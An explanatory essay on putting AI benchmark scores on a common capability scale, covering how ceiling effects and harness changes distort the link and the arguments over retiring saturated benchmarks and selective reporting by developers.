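Scores on an old and a new test can be put on the same scale using models that took both. Suppose both tests have a slope of 1 and the old test has a difficulty of 0. Model P scores 50% on the old test, so its capability is 0. Model Q scores 88% on the old test, so its capability is about 2. Q scores 27% on the new test, which puts it about one unit below that test's difficulty, so the new test's difficulty is about 3. Model R takes only the new test and scores 73%, so its capability is about 4. P and R can now be compared even though they never took the same test. Real benchmarks differ in slope, so linking them reliably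 requires several models that took both.

Epoch AI combined about 40 benchmarks and 200 models this way. It estimated that the best models improved by about 0.6 units a year, roughly the improvement from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. No single benchmark could have shown the whole trend, because models go too quickly from scoring near zero to near 100%.

### Why the ceiling makes the link less precise

Near the ceiling the curve is almost flat, so a large difference in capability produces only a small difference in score. The slope of the curve at score $s$ is $\alpha s(1-s)$. Dividing the sampling error of a score on $n$ questions by this slope gives the approximate error in capability:

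$$SE(C) \approx \frac{1}{\alpha\sqrt{n\,s(1-s)}}$$

For a test with 500 questions and a slope of 1, the errors are as follows.

| True score | Sampling error in capability | Error in capability if the score is one point too low |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 95% | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 99% | 0.45 | 0.70 |

Adding questions reduces the sampling error but not the error in the last column, which could come from wrong reference answers or a strict scoring rule. A one-point error of this kind is harmless when scores are around 50%, but at 99% it is a bigger problem than sampling error. A test is therefore most useful for linking before it saturates, so maintainers who plan to replace it should run several models on both versions while its scores are still moderate.

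### When the interface changed between runs

Running some models on both the old and new tests doesn't help put the tests on one scale if the old harness misread some of those models' answers. Suppose P is a base model with an estimated capability of 0, and Q and R are chat models. Q was run on both tests, but R was run only on the new one. The old harness misread some of Q's answers, so Q scored 73% instead of 88%, and its estimated capability is 1 instead of 2. Q's score on the new test is unchanged, so the new test's estimated difficulty falls from 3 to 2, and R's estimated capability falls from 4 to 3. This cuts R's lead over P by a quarter.

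Adding more chat models wouldn't reveal the mistake if the harness lowered all their results by the same amount on the capability scale. Their results would be consistent with one another, so the link would look precise. If the harness had also lowered P's result by that amount, the method would have rated the old test as harder, and the differences between models would have been correct.

An evaluator can guard against this by rerunning some older models through the new interface and treating the old and new runs as separate tests. Epoch AI did something similar when it retested key models after upgrading its SWE-bench Verified software. But the method still gives each model a single capability estimate, so it can't represent a model that does well in one scaffold and badly in another, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did on GAIA. Epoch AI acknowledges that its estimates can vary with how evaluators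 run the models, and lists software for like-for-like comparisons as future work.

### Two objections to frequent retirement

One objection to replacing tests is that it often breaks the trend lines people use to follow progress. Users of the Open LLM Leaderboard raised it in 2024. In a discussion titled *Archive of the last leaderboard*, someone who relied on the old scores for work complained that they had disappeared, although Hugging Face had kept them in its *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive*, which is still online. The maintainers had mentioned the archive in a blog post and the documentation, but users were looking on the leaderboard itself. Following San Joaquin and colleagues' advice to use the original channels would have avoided the confusion.

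An archive preserves a retired benchmark's scores, but extending the trend to new models requires running some of the same models on both the old benchmark and its replacement. These runs cost money, especially for agents, and developers may have withdrawn the older models. Still, keeping a saturated benchmark wouldn't extend the trend either, because scores stop rising at the ceiling even if models keep improving.

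The other objection is that developers could use retirement to get rid of tests on which they do badly, as critics accused OpenAI of doing with SWE-bench Pro. San Joaquin and colleagues worry instead that companies have little reason to retire tests on which they do well. Both risks come from letting a company decide whether to retire a benchmark that ranks its own model. An independent body could decide instead, following rules that the benchmark's creators set in advance and publishing its verdict on each faulty item. Developers could also report one last score for their newest model, so that readers could see whether they stood to gain from the retirement.

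Developers can already hide a poor result without a benchmark being formally retired, though. Reuel and colleagues note that companies choose which benchmarks to report and don't have to explain their choice. A public list of retired tests would make selective reporting easier to notice, because a company couldn't cite retirement as its reason for leaving out a test that wasn't on the list. Making companies report the missing score would still take outside pressure, and Reuel and colleagues suggest independent publication of results, conditions in government contracts, or a legal duty to report.
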